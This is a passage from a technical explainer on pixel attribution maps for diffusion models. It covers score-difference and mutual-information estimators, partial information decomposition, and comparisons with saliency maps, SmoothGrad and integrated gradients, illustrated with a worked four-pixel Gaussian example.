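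These values add up to the log-density ratio for the whole image, a form of the completeness property that integrated gradients also has. A pixel's value is positive if the caption improves the prediction there and negative if the caption worsens it. The value does not measure how informative the pixel would be on its own, because the network uses the whole noisy image to predict each pixel. If either eye alone would be enough to identify the dog, the values don't show that the eyes are interchangeable.

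All of this assumes perfect denoisers. With a trained network, the errors of the two predictions enter the estimate with opposite signs, so Kong and colleagues can't guarantee that it is either an upper or a lower bound.

### Squaring the difference between the predictions

Kong and colleagues' other estimator leaves out the true noise and compares only the two predictions:

$$i^o_j = \frac12 \int \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(\hat e(x_t, \varnothing) - \hat e(x_t, c)\big)_j^2\Big]\, d\lambda$$

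This is the squared difference from earlier, weighted to give it units of information. It is never negative, which makes it convenient for heat maps.

To see how the estimators are related, write $\hat e_\varnothing$ and $\hat e_c$ for the two predictions and expand the squares:

$$|e - \hat e_\varnothing|^2 - |e - \hat e_c|^2 = |\hat e_\varnothing - \hat e_c|^2 + 2\,(\hat e_\varnothing - \hat e_c)\cdot(\hat e_c - e)$$

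They differ only by the last term, whose second factor is the error of the conditional prediction. This error averages to zero over all the clean images and noise draws that could have produced a given $x_t$ under the caption $c$, because the best prediction is the average noise. The first factor is fixed once $x_t$ and $c$ are known, so the product also averages to zero, a result known as the orthogonality principle. If the error correlated with anything computable from $x_t$ and $c$, the network could use that correlation to improve its prediction, so the prediction would not be the best one.

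The argument holds only on average over all images that match the caption. For a single image, the last term generally remains, so the squared difference equals mutual information on average but doesn't equal the log-density ratio of each image. The main text of *DiffusionPID* (Zawar, Dewan and colleagues, 2024) presents the squared difference as equal to the log-density ratio, but its appendix derives the equality only for the average.

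The squared difference and the reduction in squared error can differ, as they do at the muzzle pixel. At that noise level, errors in the noise and in the clean pixel have the same size. The denoised estimates were 0.10 with the empty prompt and 0.40 with "a dog". If the pixel's true value is 0.45, the squared error falls from 0.1225 to 0.0025, a gain of 0.12. If the true value is 0.20, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.04, a gain of −0.03. The squared difference is 0.09 in both cases because it measures how far the caption moved the prediction, regardless of whether the prediction ended up closer to the true value.

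For the four-pixel example, we can compute both estimators for the whole image with exact denoisers. The table gives the information about class + in nats.

| Clean image | Standard estimator | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| $m$, typical of class + | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Halfway between the classes | 0 | 3.35 |
| $-m$, typical of class − | −9.3 | 8.4 |
| Average over images of class + | 0.66 | 0.66 |

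An image halfway between the classes is evidence for neither, and the standard estimator is zero. But the squared difference is large, because the label changes predictions that favored neither class. The squared difference is even larger for an image of the wrong class, as was the score difference at a single noise level.

Kong and colleagues still prefer the squared difference for most purposes, because it varies less between draws of noise. When they plotted both quantities against the noise level, averaging 50 draws per level, the standard estimator zigzagged and the squared difference was smoother. In some figures, they colour the heat map by the squared difference but print the total from the standard estimator, so a map with only positive values can appear with a negative total.

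They also tested the squared difference on ARO, a benchmark in which a model has to pick an image's true caption over versions with rearranged words. Picking the caption with the largest squared difference was right 69.1% of the time for relations between objects, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier method, which picked the caption with the lowest denoising error, scored 50.0%. The squared difference's success is surprising because the wrong label has the larger value in the table. A possible explanation is that a scrambled caption gives the network little usable information and so barely changes its predictions. A fluent but false caption might change them a lot, and the ARO result doesn't settle how the method would handle such captions.

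The squared difference also has a meaning that doesn't depend on whether the caption is true. Liu and colleagues point out that the size of the score difference is the error that remains after approximating the conditional score with a function that doesn't take the label as input. Dark areas of the map are where the model's score would be nearly the same without the caption.

### What to subtract

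So far the reference condition has mostly been an empty prompt, and in that case the map shows what the whole caption contributes. Using a different reference changes what the map explains, but not the procedure for computing it.

The reference can also be another class. With "cat" as the reference for "dog", the squared difference measures how far apart the two classes are. By the same orthogonality argument, its average over dog pictures equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.

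**The prompt without one word.** Suppose the caption is "a person holding an umbrella". Running the network with the full caption and again without "umbrella" gives the conditional information of that word:

$$i^o_j(x_0;\, \text{word} \mid \text{rest}) = \frac12 \int \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(\hat e(x_t, \text{rest}) - \hat e(x_t, \text{word and rest})\big)_j^2\Big]\, d\lambda$$

Kong and colleagues compared these conditional maps, made by removing a word from the full caption, with maps made by comparing the word alone with an empty prompt. The conditional maps usually showed the object more clearly against a darker background, because both predictions already took the rest of the caption into account. For an aeroplane whose caption also contained "turboprop", however, the word "airplane" alone highlighted the plane, while removing it from the full caption changed little because "turboprop"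 already implied it.

This redundancy is common for abstract words. Across images, the two measures correlated at 0.89 for nouns but at 0.17 for words such as verbs, adjectives and prepositions, whose conditional information was mostly near zero. A dark conditional map therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a word's meaning, because the other words may already supply it.

If an analyst adds a caption's words one at a time, the standard estimator gives contributions that sum to the information in the whole caption. But the split depends on the order in which the words are added, so whichever of "turboprop" and "airplane" is added first gets most of the credit. The squared difference isn't additive in this way for a single image.

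When one word in the prompt is replaced, such as "bear" with "elephant", Kong and colleagues subtract the conditional information of one word from that of the other. The shared context cancels under the standard estimator, leaving the log-density ratio between the two complete captions. Using squared differences instead gives a difference of two squares, which can be negative and isn't the same as squaring the difference between the "bear" and "elephant" predictions.

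**One of several conditions left out.** Bradley studied models that take a list of separate conditions, such as the positions of several objects in synthetic images of simple solids. The influence of condition $k$ on a pixel is

$$I_k = \big|\hat x_0(x_t, C) - \hat x_0(x_t, C_{-k})\big|_1$$

where $C$ is the full set of conditions, $C_{-k}$ is the set without condition $k$, and the bars sum the absolute differences over the colour channels. Bradley calls this a conditional gradient, although it is a finite difference that needs only forward passes. There is one value per noise level, with no sum over levels, because the aim was to see how the influence changes during denoising.

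The measure distinguished models that could draw more objects than any training image contained from models that couldn't. In models that could, pixels at high noise responded mainly to the condition for their own position. In the others, pixels near a requested position responded to several distant conditions or to none.

For Stable Diffusion XL, Bradley replaced a word's encoding with the one used for padding and left the rest of the encoded prompt unchanged. This avoids encoding a new prompt, but the text encoder had already processed the other words together with the replaced word. Their encodings may still contain information about it, so this test could understate the word's influence compared with deleting it from the prompt.

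*OpenMAP-HIE* (2026) looks for injuries in the brains of newborns deprived of oxygen and blood flow. Its reference is a model of healthy scans, and the condition is the individual baby's scan. The difference shows where that scan departs from the model's prediction for a healthy brain. Any unusual anatomy would also produce a difference, so the method keeps only differences whose direction is consistent with acute injury. An absolute or squared map would have discarded that direction.

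*Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the empty prompt with a sample of other captions. It converts each caption's total denoising error into a likelihood and compares the true caption's likelihood with the average over the other captions. The information then depends on which captions are sampled. It also no longer splits neatly into pixels, because the method sums each caption's errors over the whole image before averaging.

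### Two words at once

Leaving out one word can't show whether two words repeat each other or work together. Removing either "bed" or "mattress" from a caption may change little, since the other remains. *DiffusionPID* addresses this with partial information decomposition, which splits the information from two phrases $c_1$ and $c_2$ into four parts:

$$i(c_1, c_2; x) = r + u_1 + u_2 + q$$

Here $r$ is redundant information, which both phrases provide. The unique parts, $u_1$ and $u_2$, each come from only one phrase, and the synergy $q$ appears only when the phrases occur together. In "he swung a baseball bat", for example, "baseball" indicates which kind of bat to draw.

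A diffusion model supplies the information in each phrase and in the pair, but these three numbers can't determine four parts. Zawar and colleagues therefore add a definition of redundancy:

$$r = \min_i\big[-\log p(c_i)\big] - \min_i\big[-\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]$$

The quantity $-\log p(c_i)$ is the surprise of a phrase before the image is known, and the second minimum uses the surprise that remains once it is known. The other parts follow by subtraction, with $u_1 = i(c_1; x) - r$, $u_2$ computed the same way, and $q$ as the remainder. The prior probabilities come from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. A second version, conditional PID, conditions every term on the rest of the prompt.

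Suppose "bed" has a surprise of 4 bits and "mattress" 6 bits, and that at some pixel they provide 1 and 2 bits of information separately and 2.2 bits together. The remaining surprises are 3 and 4 bits. The redundancy is $4 - 3 = 1$ bit, "bed" has no unique information, "mattress" has 1 bit, and the synergy is 0.2 bits. If the two prior surprises are swapped and the image evidence stays the same, the redundancy becomes 2 bits, the unique information of "bed" becomes −1 bit, and the synergy rises to 1.2 bits. The map therefore depends on how common the words are, even when the image and the diffusion model are unchanged.

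In both cases, the redundancy equals the information in the more common word. This follows from the definition whenever the words' prior surprises differ by more than their information does. Single pixels carry very little information; Kong and colleagues' colour scale for edited images ends at 0.15 bits per pixel. At such values, one word only needs to be about 11% more probable than the other for the redundancy map to equal the more common word's information map.

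This makes some of the published examples hard to interpret. Zawar and colleagues show a redundancy map for "bed" and "mattress" that highlights the bed, as they expected for synonyms, but an ordinary map of either word might highlight it too. They report that overlaps between ordinary maps are much sparser, but they computed those overlaps after removing all values less than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which makes any map sparse.

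They also computed redundancy for whole images to look for gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, "doctor" had a redundancy of 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female", while "babysitter" had 0.240 with "male" and 0.531 with "female". These values fit familiar stereotypes, but the formula also contains BERT's probabilities for the words, so they may partly reflect the language model.

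## How does it relate to saliency maps, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad?

Researchers made pixel maps from the gradients of image classifiers long before they could make them from the score differences of diffusion models. Like saliency maps, score-difference maps use a gradient. Like SmoothGrad, they average over noisy copies of the image, and like integrated gradients, they accumulate contributions along a path. The methods differ in which function's gradient they use and in what their pixel values add up to.

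### Saliency maps

A classifier network outputs one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Classifier papers often call the logit a "class score", which is unrelated to the score of a diffusion model.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the logit $S_c$ of a class. For a linear classifier, the coefficients would give the ranking directly. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one photograph $x$ a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the gradient. The saliency of pixel $j$ is

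$$M_j = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{jk}}\right|$$

where $k$ runs over the colour channels. The map takes one backward pass and marks the pixels where a small change would alter the logit most.

A score difference is also a plain gradient, but it comes from the implicit classifier, which takes the noise level into account, and it is the gradient of a log probability instead of a logit. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when they generated typical images of a class, because a class's probability can also rise when the other classes become less likely. For the same reason, a pixel can have a high score difference for "dog" mainly because it rules out "cat".

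Logits have a different problem. The probabilities don't determine them, since adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the gradients but not the probabilities. For instance, the log-density of a class's images plus the log frequency of the class is a valid logit, because exponentiating and normalizing these values gives the class probabilities by Bayes' rule. The gradient of this logit is the conditional score alone, which includes generic image structure.

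In the four-pixel example, with class means $m = (2, 1, 0, 0)$ and $-m$, the conditional score is zero for every pixel at the clean image $x = m$. The logits $m \cdot x$ and $-m \cdot x$ define the same classifier, but the gradient of the class + logit is (2, 1, 0, 0). The gradient of the log probability is (0.00018, 0.00009, 0, 0), which also weights the first two pixels 2:1 but is tiny because of saturation.

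Like the maps of Kong and colleagues, a saliency map may pick out only the most distinctive parts of an object. Simonyan and colleagues therefore took the most and least salient pixels as samples of the object's and the background's colours, rather than using the thresholded map as an outline. A segmentation program then used these samples to find the rest of the object.

### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps often look grainy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the gradient fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. They moved a photograph along a short line to a copy that looked identical to a person, and the partial derivatives at one pixel changed considerably on the way, although the network classified every image on the line correctly. Their remedy is to average the gradient over noisy copies:

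$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \sigma e_i)$$

Each $e_i$ is an independent draw of standard Gaussian noise. In the SmoothGrad experiments, a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range usually worked well, and using more than 50 samples made little difference.

For an image with pixel values from −1 to 1, SmoothGrad's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to a log signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.2 to 1.8. Kong and colleagues sampled log ratios from −5 to 7, so their maps also cover much heavier noise, at which SmoothGrad's classifier would be unreliable.

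SmoothGrad applies a single fixed classifier to all the noisy copies, and developers usually train that classifier on clean photographs. Tan (2024), in *DAM*, warns that the gradients of such a classifier may be biased on very noisy inputs, since it has had no similar inputs in training. The implicit classifier changes with the noise level. Its probability for a noisy image is the average of the clean-image probabilities over all the clean images that could lie behind it:

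$$p_t(c \mid x_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(c \mid x_0)\,\big|\, x_t\,\big]$$

This leads to another description of the score difference. Conditioning on the label gives more weight to plausible clean images that fit the label, so the denoised estimates differ by

$$\hat x_0(x_t, c) - \hat x_0(x_t, \varnothing) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(x_0,\; p(c \mid x_0)\,\big|\, x_t\big)}{p_t(c \mid x_t)}$$

The score difference at a pixel is large if the pixel's brightness varies with the probability of the label across the clean images compatible with $x_t$. In the dog photograph, the muzzle gets a high value because compatible images with a brighter muzzle edge tend to show dogs, while those with a darker edge tend to show tree stumps. SmoothGrad only compares slightly different noisy images, not a set of plausible clean ones.

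In the four-pixel example with noise of standard deviation 2, SmoothGrad applied to the log probability gives the first two pixels 0.55 and 0.27. Averaging the score difference over the same noisy images gives them 0.17 and 0.08. The pattern is the same, but the noise-aware classifier responds less to each pixel because a noisy value is weaker evidence. Both methods avoid the near-zero gradient at the clean image because some noise samples move the image to where the class is less certain.

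Smilkov and colleagues also found that training a classifier on noisy images made its maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. Diffusion models are likewise trained on noisy images, at every noise level. But averaging cancels random fluctuations in SmoothGrad's signed gradients, and it doesn't do so for squared score differences.

A smoother map can still be a poor account of the classifier. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) compared several methods on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. SmoothGrad put 57% of its positive attribution inside the object's outline, compared with 49% for the plain gradient. They also removed random sets of pixels and tested whether the sum of the removed pixels' attributions predicted the change in the logit. The correlation was about zero for SmoothGrad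 and the plain gradient, and 0.02 for integrated gradients.

### Integrated gradients

SmoothGrad addresses fluctuations in the gradient, whereas *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) aims to address saturation.

Their method, integrated gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that represents the absence of information, usually a black image. It follows the straight line from baseline to image and adds up the gradients on the way. For an output $F$, pixel $j$ receives

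$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

Each small step changes $F$ by the sum, over pixels, of the gradient times the pixel's displacement. Adding up the steps therefore gives completeness:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j = F(x) - F(x')$$

20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum and using more evaluations if it is too far off.

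We can apply integrated gradients to the four-pixel example, with $F$ as the log probability of class + and an all-zero baseline. The baseline lies halfway between the class means, so $F$ rises from $\log 0.5 = -0.693$ at the baseline to almost 0 at the input. The gradient is always proportional to $m$, and the displacement is also $m$, so each pixel's share of the rise is proportional to $m_j^2$. The first pixel gets 0.554 and the second 0.139. This ratio is 4:1, compared with 2:1 for the plain gradient, because the first pixel also moves twice as far.

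About 99% of this total accumulates in the first half of the path, where the class is still uncertain. Murphy and Shrestha found that most of the integrated gradients attribution in ResNet-50 also accumulated early in the path, far from the actual photograph. The map can therefore reflect how the network responds to dim, washed-out versions of the image.

The result also depends on the path. Multiplying the gradient by the displacement at every step gives a complete attribution along any smooth path from baseline to image. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first, to reduce noise in the map. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds the dominant structure of the image before the details, much as a diffusion model does during generation.

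Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It gives four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. Such results can justify choosing a particular path method for a fixed function, but they don't directly cover a classifier that changes along the path.

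### From a baseline image to pure noise

Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients is awkward. If the baseline is black, black pixels don't differ from it and always get zero attribution, so the map of a black ball on a white background can't highlight the ball. A black image is also unlike the images the classifier was trained on. Starting the path to a photograph from pure noise instead of black looks like a natural replacement.

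Sundararajan and colleagues mention that an image of random noise, like a black image, represents the absence of objects. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried both baselines on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020). They replaced the regions with the highest attribution by random values and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output. A lower area means that the map found more influential regions. For DenseNet121, the area was 23.63 with a black baseline and 21.51 with a single noise image. Goh and colleagues still object that a noise image is as foreign to the classifier as a black one, so the classifier's output for it has no clear meaning.

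The implicit classifier does not have this problem. At the start of the path, the probability of the label is its overall frequency $p(c)$, whatever the noise looks like. The baseline is therefore more a lack of information about the image than a particular image, and a pixel doesn't lose its attribution for matching the baseline's value.

### Why adding up score differences is not complete

It is tempting to apply the formula for integrated gradients to the noise path by multiplying each score difference by the pixel's displacement over one step and adding up the products. But these products don't sum to the change in the label's log probability. Two things change along the path, the noisy image and the classifier itself. By the chain rule,

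$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_t(c \mid x_t) = \sum_j (\Delta\,\text{score})_j\,\frac{dx_{t,j}}{dt} \;+\; \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(c \mid x)\Big|_{x = x_t}$$

The sum of products contains only the first term. The second term is the change in log probability that would occur if the noise level changed but the pixels did not. Integrated gradients has no such term because its function $F$ is fixed.

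When the image is held fixed, the missing term accounts for the entire change in log probability. If the noisy image in the four-pixel example stays at $m$ while the noise level falls from infinity to zero, no pixel changes, so every product is zero and so is the total attribution. Yet the log probability of class + rises from −0.693 to almost 0, because the same pixel values are stronger evidence when they contain less noise.

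Real noise makes the pixels move, but the products still don't sum to the rise in log probability. Suppose we keep one draw of noise $e$ and shrink it, so that the noisy image is $m + s e$. If the noise pushes the image towards class +, the image moves back towards class − as the noise shrinks, and the sum of products is negative. If the noise pushes the image towards class −, the sum is positive. The log probability rises by 0.693 in both cases. Averaged over all draws, the products sum to about 0.58, and the missing term accounts for the other 0.12.

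The missing term can also be split among the pixels. If the forward process adds noise without shrinking the image, and $v = s^2$ is the noise variance, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v}\log p_t(c \mid x) = \frac12\sum_j\left[\frac{\partial(\Delta\,\text{score})_j}{\partial x_j} + (\text{conditional score})_j^2 - (\text{unconditional score})_j^2\right]$$

This follows because adding Gaussian noise spreads out a density in the way heat spreads through a solid. Adding these values to the products would give a complete map. However, the derivative inside the bracket measures how each output pixel responds to the input pixel at the same position, and computing it would require differentiating through the diffusion network many times or estimating the result from random samples. Either would remove the advantage of needing only forward passes.

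Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, has a similar extra term for a different reason. It explains an ordinary classifier by its average output over a cloud of random images. For photographs, the cloud starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each pixel, and gradually narrows around the photograph until the standard deviation is 0.25. Both the mean $\mu_j$ and the variance $\sigma_j^2$ change, so with $G$ for the average output and $\tau$ for the position along the path, pixel $j$ receives

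$$\int_0^1\left[\frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_j}\frac{d\mu_j}{d\tau} + \frac{\partial G}{\partial \log\sigma_j^2}\frac{d\log\sigma_j^2}{d\tau}\right]d\tau$$

Leaving out the variance term would break completeness, just as leaving out the change in noise level does for the diffusion model. Reveal-IG's cloud still has some width at the end, so its attributions add up to the change in the classifier's average output, and the final average may differ from the output for the photograph itself.

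### What the standard information estimator adds up

With perfect denoisers, the standard information estimator gives $\log p(c \mid x_0) - \log p(c)$, the total that the sum of products misses. Its derivation accounts for how the whole log-density ratio changes with the noise level, so the estimator includes both the change in the classifier and the movement of the pixels. It needs no second derivatives because it compares both predictions with the known clean image.

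For the clean image $m$ in the four-pixel example, the standard estimator gives the first two pixels 0.554 and 0.139, exactly the values from integrated gradients. Every method in the table gives the other two pixels zero.

| Method at $x = m$ | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient of the log probability | 0.00018 | 0.00009 | no fixed meaning |
| SmoothGrad, noise 2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | no fixed meaning |
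| Average score difference, noise 2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | no fixed meaning |
| Score difference times displacement, averaged over noise | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.554 | 0.139 | 0.693 |
| Standard information estimator | 0.554 | 0.139 | 0.693 |
| Squared difference of predictions | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

The two methods match exactly because of symmetry. The image $m$ and the zero baseline both lie on the line through the two class means, and each class varies equally in all directions. Both attributions therefore depend only on the direction $m$, and both methods divide their total among the pixels in proportion to $m_j^2$. Since the totals are equal, each pixel receives the same attribution from both methods.

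The attributions no longer match when the image is off this line. For example, the clean image $(2.5, 0, 0, 0)$ is as likely to belong to class + as $m$ is, so the total is again 0.693. Integrated gradients assigns all of it to the first pixel, because the second has the same value as the baseline. The standard estimator gives 0.76 to the first pixel and −0.07 to the second. The second value is negative because the label moves the denoiser's prediction for that pixel closer to 1, away from the true value of 0.

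Neither answer is a mistake, because the two methods divide up different quantities. Integrated gradients divides up the change in the classifier's output as the pixels move from the baseline to the image, so a pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution. The standard estimator divides up an improvement in prediction, and the label can affect the prediction at any pixel. Completeness only fixes the sum of the attributions, so two complete maps of the same image can differ even in which pixels have negative attributions.

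### Methods in between

Several methods combine parts of these approaches. Most still explain an ordinary classifier, and those that use a diffusion model use it to supply realistic images or a path. Their maps describe the classifier, not what the diffusion model has learned about the label.

SmoothTaylor, by Goh and colleagues, replaces the fixed baseline with random points near the image. For each point $z = x + \sigma e$, it estimates the change in output from $z$ to $x$ using the gradient at $z$, and then averages over the points:

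$$\mathrm{SmoothTaylor}_j = \mathbb{E}_e\left[(x_j - z_j)\,\frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial z_j}\right]$$

This removes the need to choose a baseline. Goh and colleagues show that the method is a special case of SmoothGrad that multiplies the gradient by the noise before averaging. They used 100 to 200 points per image and report that the maps are smoother and more sensitive than those from integrated gradients.

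They say that SmoothTaylor satisfies completeness "loosely". The gap can be large even for simple functions. Suppose the output is $f(x) = -x^2$ and the image is a single pixel with value 0. The output at a nearby point a distance $d$ away is lower by $d^2$, but the formula assigns $2d^2$ because it multiplies the whole distance by the steepest slope along the way. Any function with constant curvature gives the same factor of two on average. SmoothTaylor also compares the image only with its close neighbours, so it usually divides up a small change in the output rather than the output as a whole.

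Tan's method, Integrated Gradients for Diffusion, takes its path from a diffusion model. It explains classifiers of point clouds, which represent a three-dimensional object by points on its surface. A diffusion model generates an object of the chosen class while the classifier's gradient steers it, and the method reuses those gradients:

$$\mathrm{IGD} = (x_0 - x_T)\times\frac1T\sum_{t}\frac{\partial F(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

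The baseline $x_T$ is the initial noise, and $x_0$ is the finished object. To steer the early steps, Tan trained a second copy of the classifier on noisy objects and gradually switched to the original. The attribution formula uses the original classifier $F$ throughout. Computing the map takes almost no extra computation because it reuses the steering gradients, but the map explains an object the model generated, such as a typical chair, rather than one the user supplied.

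Because $F$ does not change with the noise level, this sum has no missing time term. It can still differ from the total change in $F$, because the sampling path is curved and the formula multiplies the average gradient by the total displacement. Suppose $F = x_1^2$, and $x_1$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays at 1. The average gradient is 1 in the first half and 2 in the second, so the formula gives 1.5, but $F$ rises by only 1. Multiplying each gradient by the displacement of its own step would give the right total.

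*Denoising Diffusion Path* also uses an auxiliary diffusion model to build the path, because the intermediate images in ordinary integrated gradients often look unlike the classifier's training data, which adds noise to the attribution. *Diffusion Models for Attribution* is closer to the work of Kong and colleagues, since it computes attributions using the link between denoising error and mutual information.

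FreeMCG, by Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, explains a classifier whose internals the analyst can't access. It adds noise to the photograph at several levels and uses an unconditional diffusion model to denoise each copy in one step. This produces a set of similar, fairly realistic images. The classifier then processes each of them, and the program measures how the pixels and the logits vary together:

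$$g = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat x^{(k)} - \bar x\big)\big(f(\hat x^{(k)}) - \bar f\,\big)^{\!\top}(u_c - p)$$

Here $\hat x^{(k)}$ is one of the $K$ denoised copies, $f$ gives the logits, and bars mark averages over the copies. The vector $u_c$ has a 1 for class $c$ and zeros elsewhere, and $p$ contains the classifier's probabilities. With four classes and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the last factor for the first class is (0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1). A pixel therefore gets a high value if its changes accompany a rise in the logit for class $c$ and a fall in the others.

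FreeMCG's method closely resembles the covariance formula for the difference in denoised estimates. In both, a pixel matters if its brightness varies with the classifier's output for the label across plausible versions of the image. FreeMCG calculates this covariance from a sample of images and a separate classifier, while the difference between a conditional diffusion model's two predictions gives it directly for the implicit classifier. FreeMCG also uses logits instead of probabilities, and its denoised copies are averages of plausible images, so they vary less than the images themselves.

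Kim and colleagues found that several noise levels were crucial for capturing both coarse and fine features. They tested the maps on ImageNet photographs and chest X-rays by removing pixels in order of attribution and filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels. The classifier's performance fell faster with FreeMCG than with the plain gradient, integrated gradients, or the gradient multiplied by the image. This supports the idea of comparing plausible images, but the maps explain a separate classifier, so the result doesn't test score-difference maps directly.

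The next table compares the methods, including the compute each needs to produce one map with typical settings from the papers. A gradient evaluation is one forward and one backward pass through a classifier, which is often much smaller than a diffusion network.

| Method | Function explained | Path | Baseline | Completeness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Logit of a classifier | None | None | No | 1 gradient evaluation |
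| SmoothGrad | Logit of a classifier | None; noisy copies of the image | None | No | About 50 gradient evaluations |
| Integrated gradients | Output of a classifier | Straight line | Often a black image | Yes | 20–300 gradient evaluations |
| Reveal-IG | Average output of a classifier over random images | Narrowing cloud of images | Wide cloud with mean 0 | Yes, for the average output | 500 gradient evaluations; about 7 times the time of 50-step integrated gradients |
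| SmoothTaylor | Output of a classifier | None; random points near the image | No fixed one | Only loosely | 100–200 gradient evaluations |
| Integrated Gradients for Diffusion | Output of a classifier | Sampling path of a diffusion model | Initial noise | Not guaranteed | Almost none beyond guided sampling |
| FreeMCG | Output of a classifier | None; denoised copies of the image | Average of the copies | No guarantee | $K$ denoiser runs and $K$ classifier runs |
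| Score difference times displacement | Implicit classifier | From noise to image | Pure noise | No, because the classifier changes too | 2 denoiser runs per noise level |
| Squared difference of predictions | Implicit classifier | Independent noise levels | Pure noise | Only on average over images that match the label | 2 denoiser runs per noise level, often 200 in all |
| Standard information estimator | Implicit classifier | Independent noise levels | Pure noise | Yes, with perfect denoisers | 2 denoiser runs per noise level, often 200 in all |

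## Which noise levels carry the information?

Most score-difference maps combine many noise levels, but the levels don't contribute equally. In the four-pixel example, the score difference peaked at a moderate noise level and was smaller at lower and higher levels. Trained image models behave similarly, and the position of the peak depends on the picture, the label and the reference condition. A map that leaves out the levels near the peak can miss most of the label's influence.

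### Where the label becomes uncertain

If we gradually add noise to a photograph of a dog, the label is obvious at first and impossible to guess by the end. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, track the change with the conditional entropy $H(c \mid x_t)$, the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the noisy image is known. For classes $k$ and $l$, it grows at the rate

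$$\frac{d}{dt}H(c \mid x_t) = \frac{g_t^2}{4}\sum_{k,l} p(k)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[p_t(l\mid x_t)\,\big|\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid k)-\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid l)\big|^2\,\Big|\,k\Big]$$

where $g_t$ again sets how fast the forward process adds noise. Each term multiplies two factors: the probability that the noisy image still leaves for a competing class $l$ when the true class is $k$, and the squared distance between the scores of the two classes. At low noise the first factor is almost zero, because the image rules out the competitors. At high noise the second is almost zero, because the noise has made the classes nearly identical. The product is only large in between.

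This rate is closely related to the score difference. The unconditional score is the average of the class scores, weighted by the current class probabilities, and substituting it into the formula gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}H(c\mid x_t)=\frac{g_t^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta\,\text{score}|^2\,\big]$$

The mean squared score difference is therefore, up to a known factor, the rate at which images lose information about their label as the noise increases. Kong and colleagues' squared-difference estimator integrates the same quantity in other units. Plotting this quantity against the noise level shows which noise levels carry the label information, on average over images.

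For two Gaussian classes, the outcome depends only on the squared distance between the noisy class means divided by the variance within each class. Handke and colleagues show that the entropy changes appreciably only while this ratio is neither very large nor very small. Two classes that look alike therefore become hard to tell apart at lower noise than two very different classes. By this reasoning, a map of "husky" against "wolf" should draw on lower noise levels than a map of "husky" against "aeroplane", even for the same photograph.

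Handke and colleagues also estimated the entropy in EDM2-XS, a small ImageNet model, and in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In both models, the estimates identified the noise levels at which class features emerge. They can also restrict the calculation to a single distinction, such as one class against all the others, to find the noise levels at which the model settles it.

Model error is a further problem at low noise. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the label often carries little information compared with everything the model stores about images, and that the score must become large in the last stages of generation. The score difference there is a small gap between two large outputs, so a slight error in either can be larger than the gap, as Backour and colleagues found in a small ImageNet model.

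### Curves for ten photographs

Kong and colleagues compared their two estimators by plotting both against the noise level for ten COCO photographs, at 200 levels each. They also made pixel maps at 20 levels. The object's pixels stood out best near the peaks of the curves. At lower noise the highlighted pixels became sparse, and at higher noise the maps became chaotic.

Both effects have plausible explanations. At low noise, the noisy image already shows the object's shape, so the caption can only help with the few details still uncertain. At high noise, the network has little information except the caption, so its prediction may put the object somewhere else. The class template that Li and colleagues found in the score difference would have the same effect. However, Kong and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and ten photographs are too few to show how much the best noise level varies.

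They also compared maps made from different numbers of noise levels. They applied a threshold to each map to outline the object, then measured its overlap with a hand-drawn outline as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The mean overlap was 21.7% with one level, 32.3% with 50, 33.2% with 100 and 33.6% with 200, so most of the improvement came from going from one level to 50. Marking the whole image as the object gives 14.9%.

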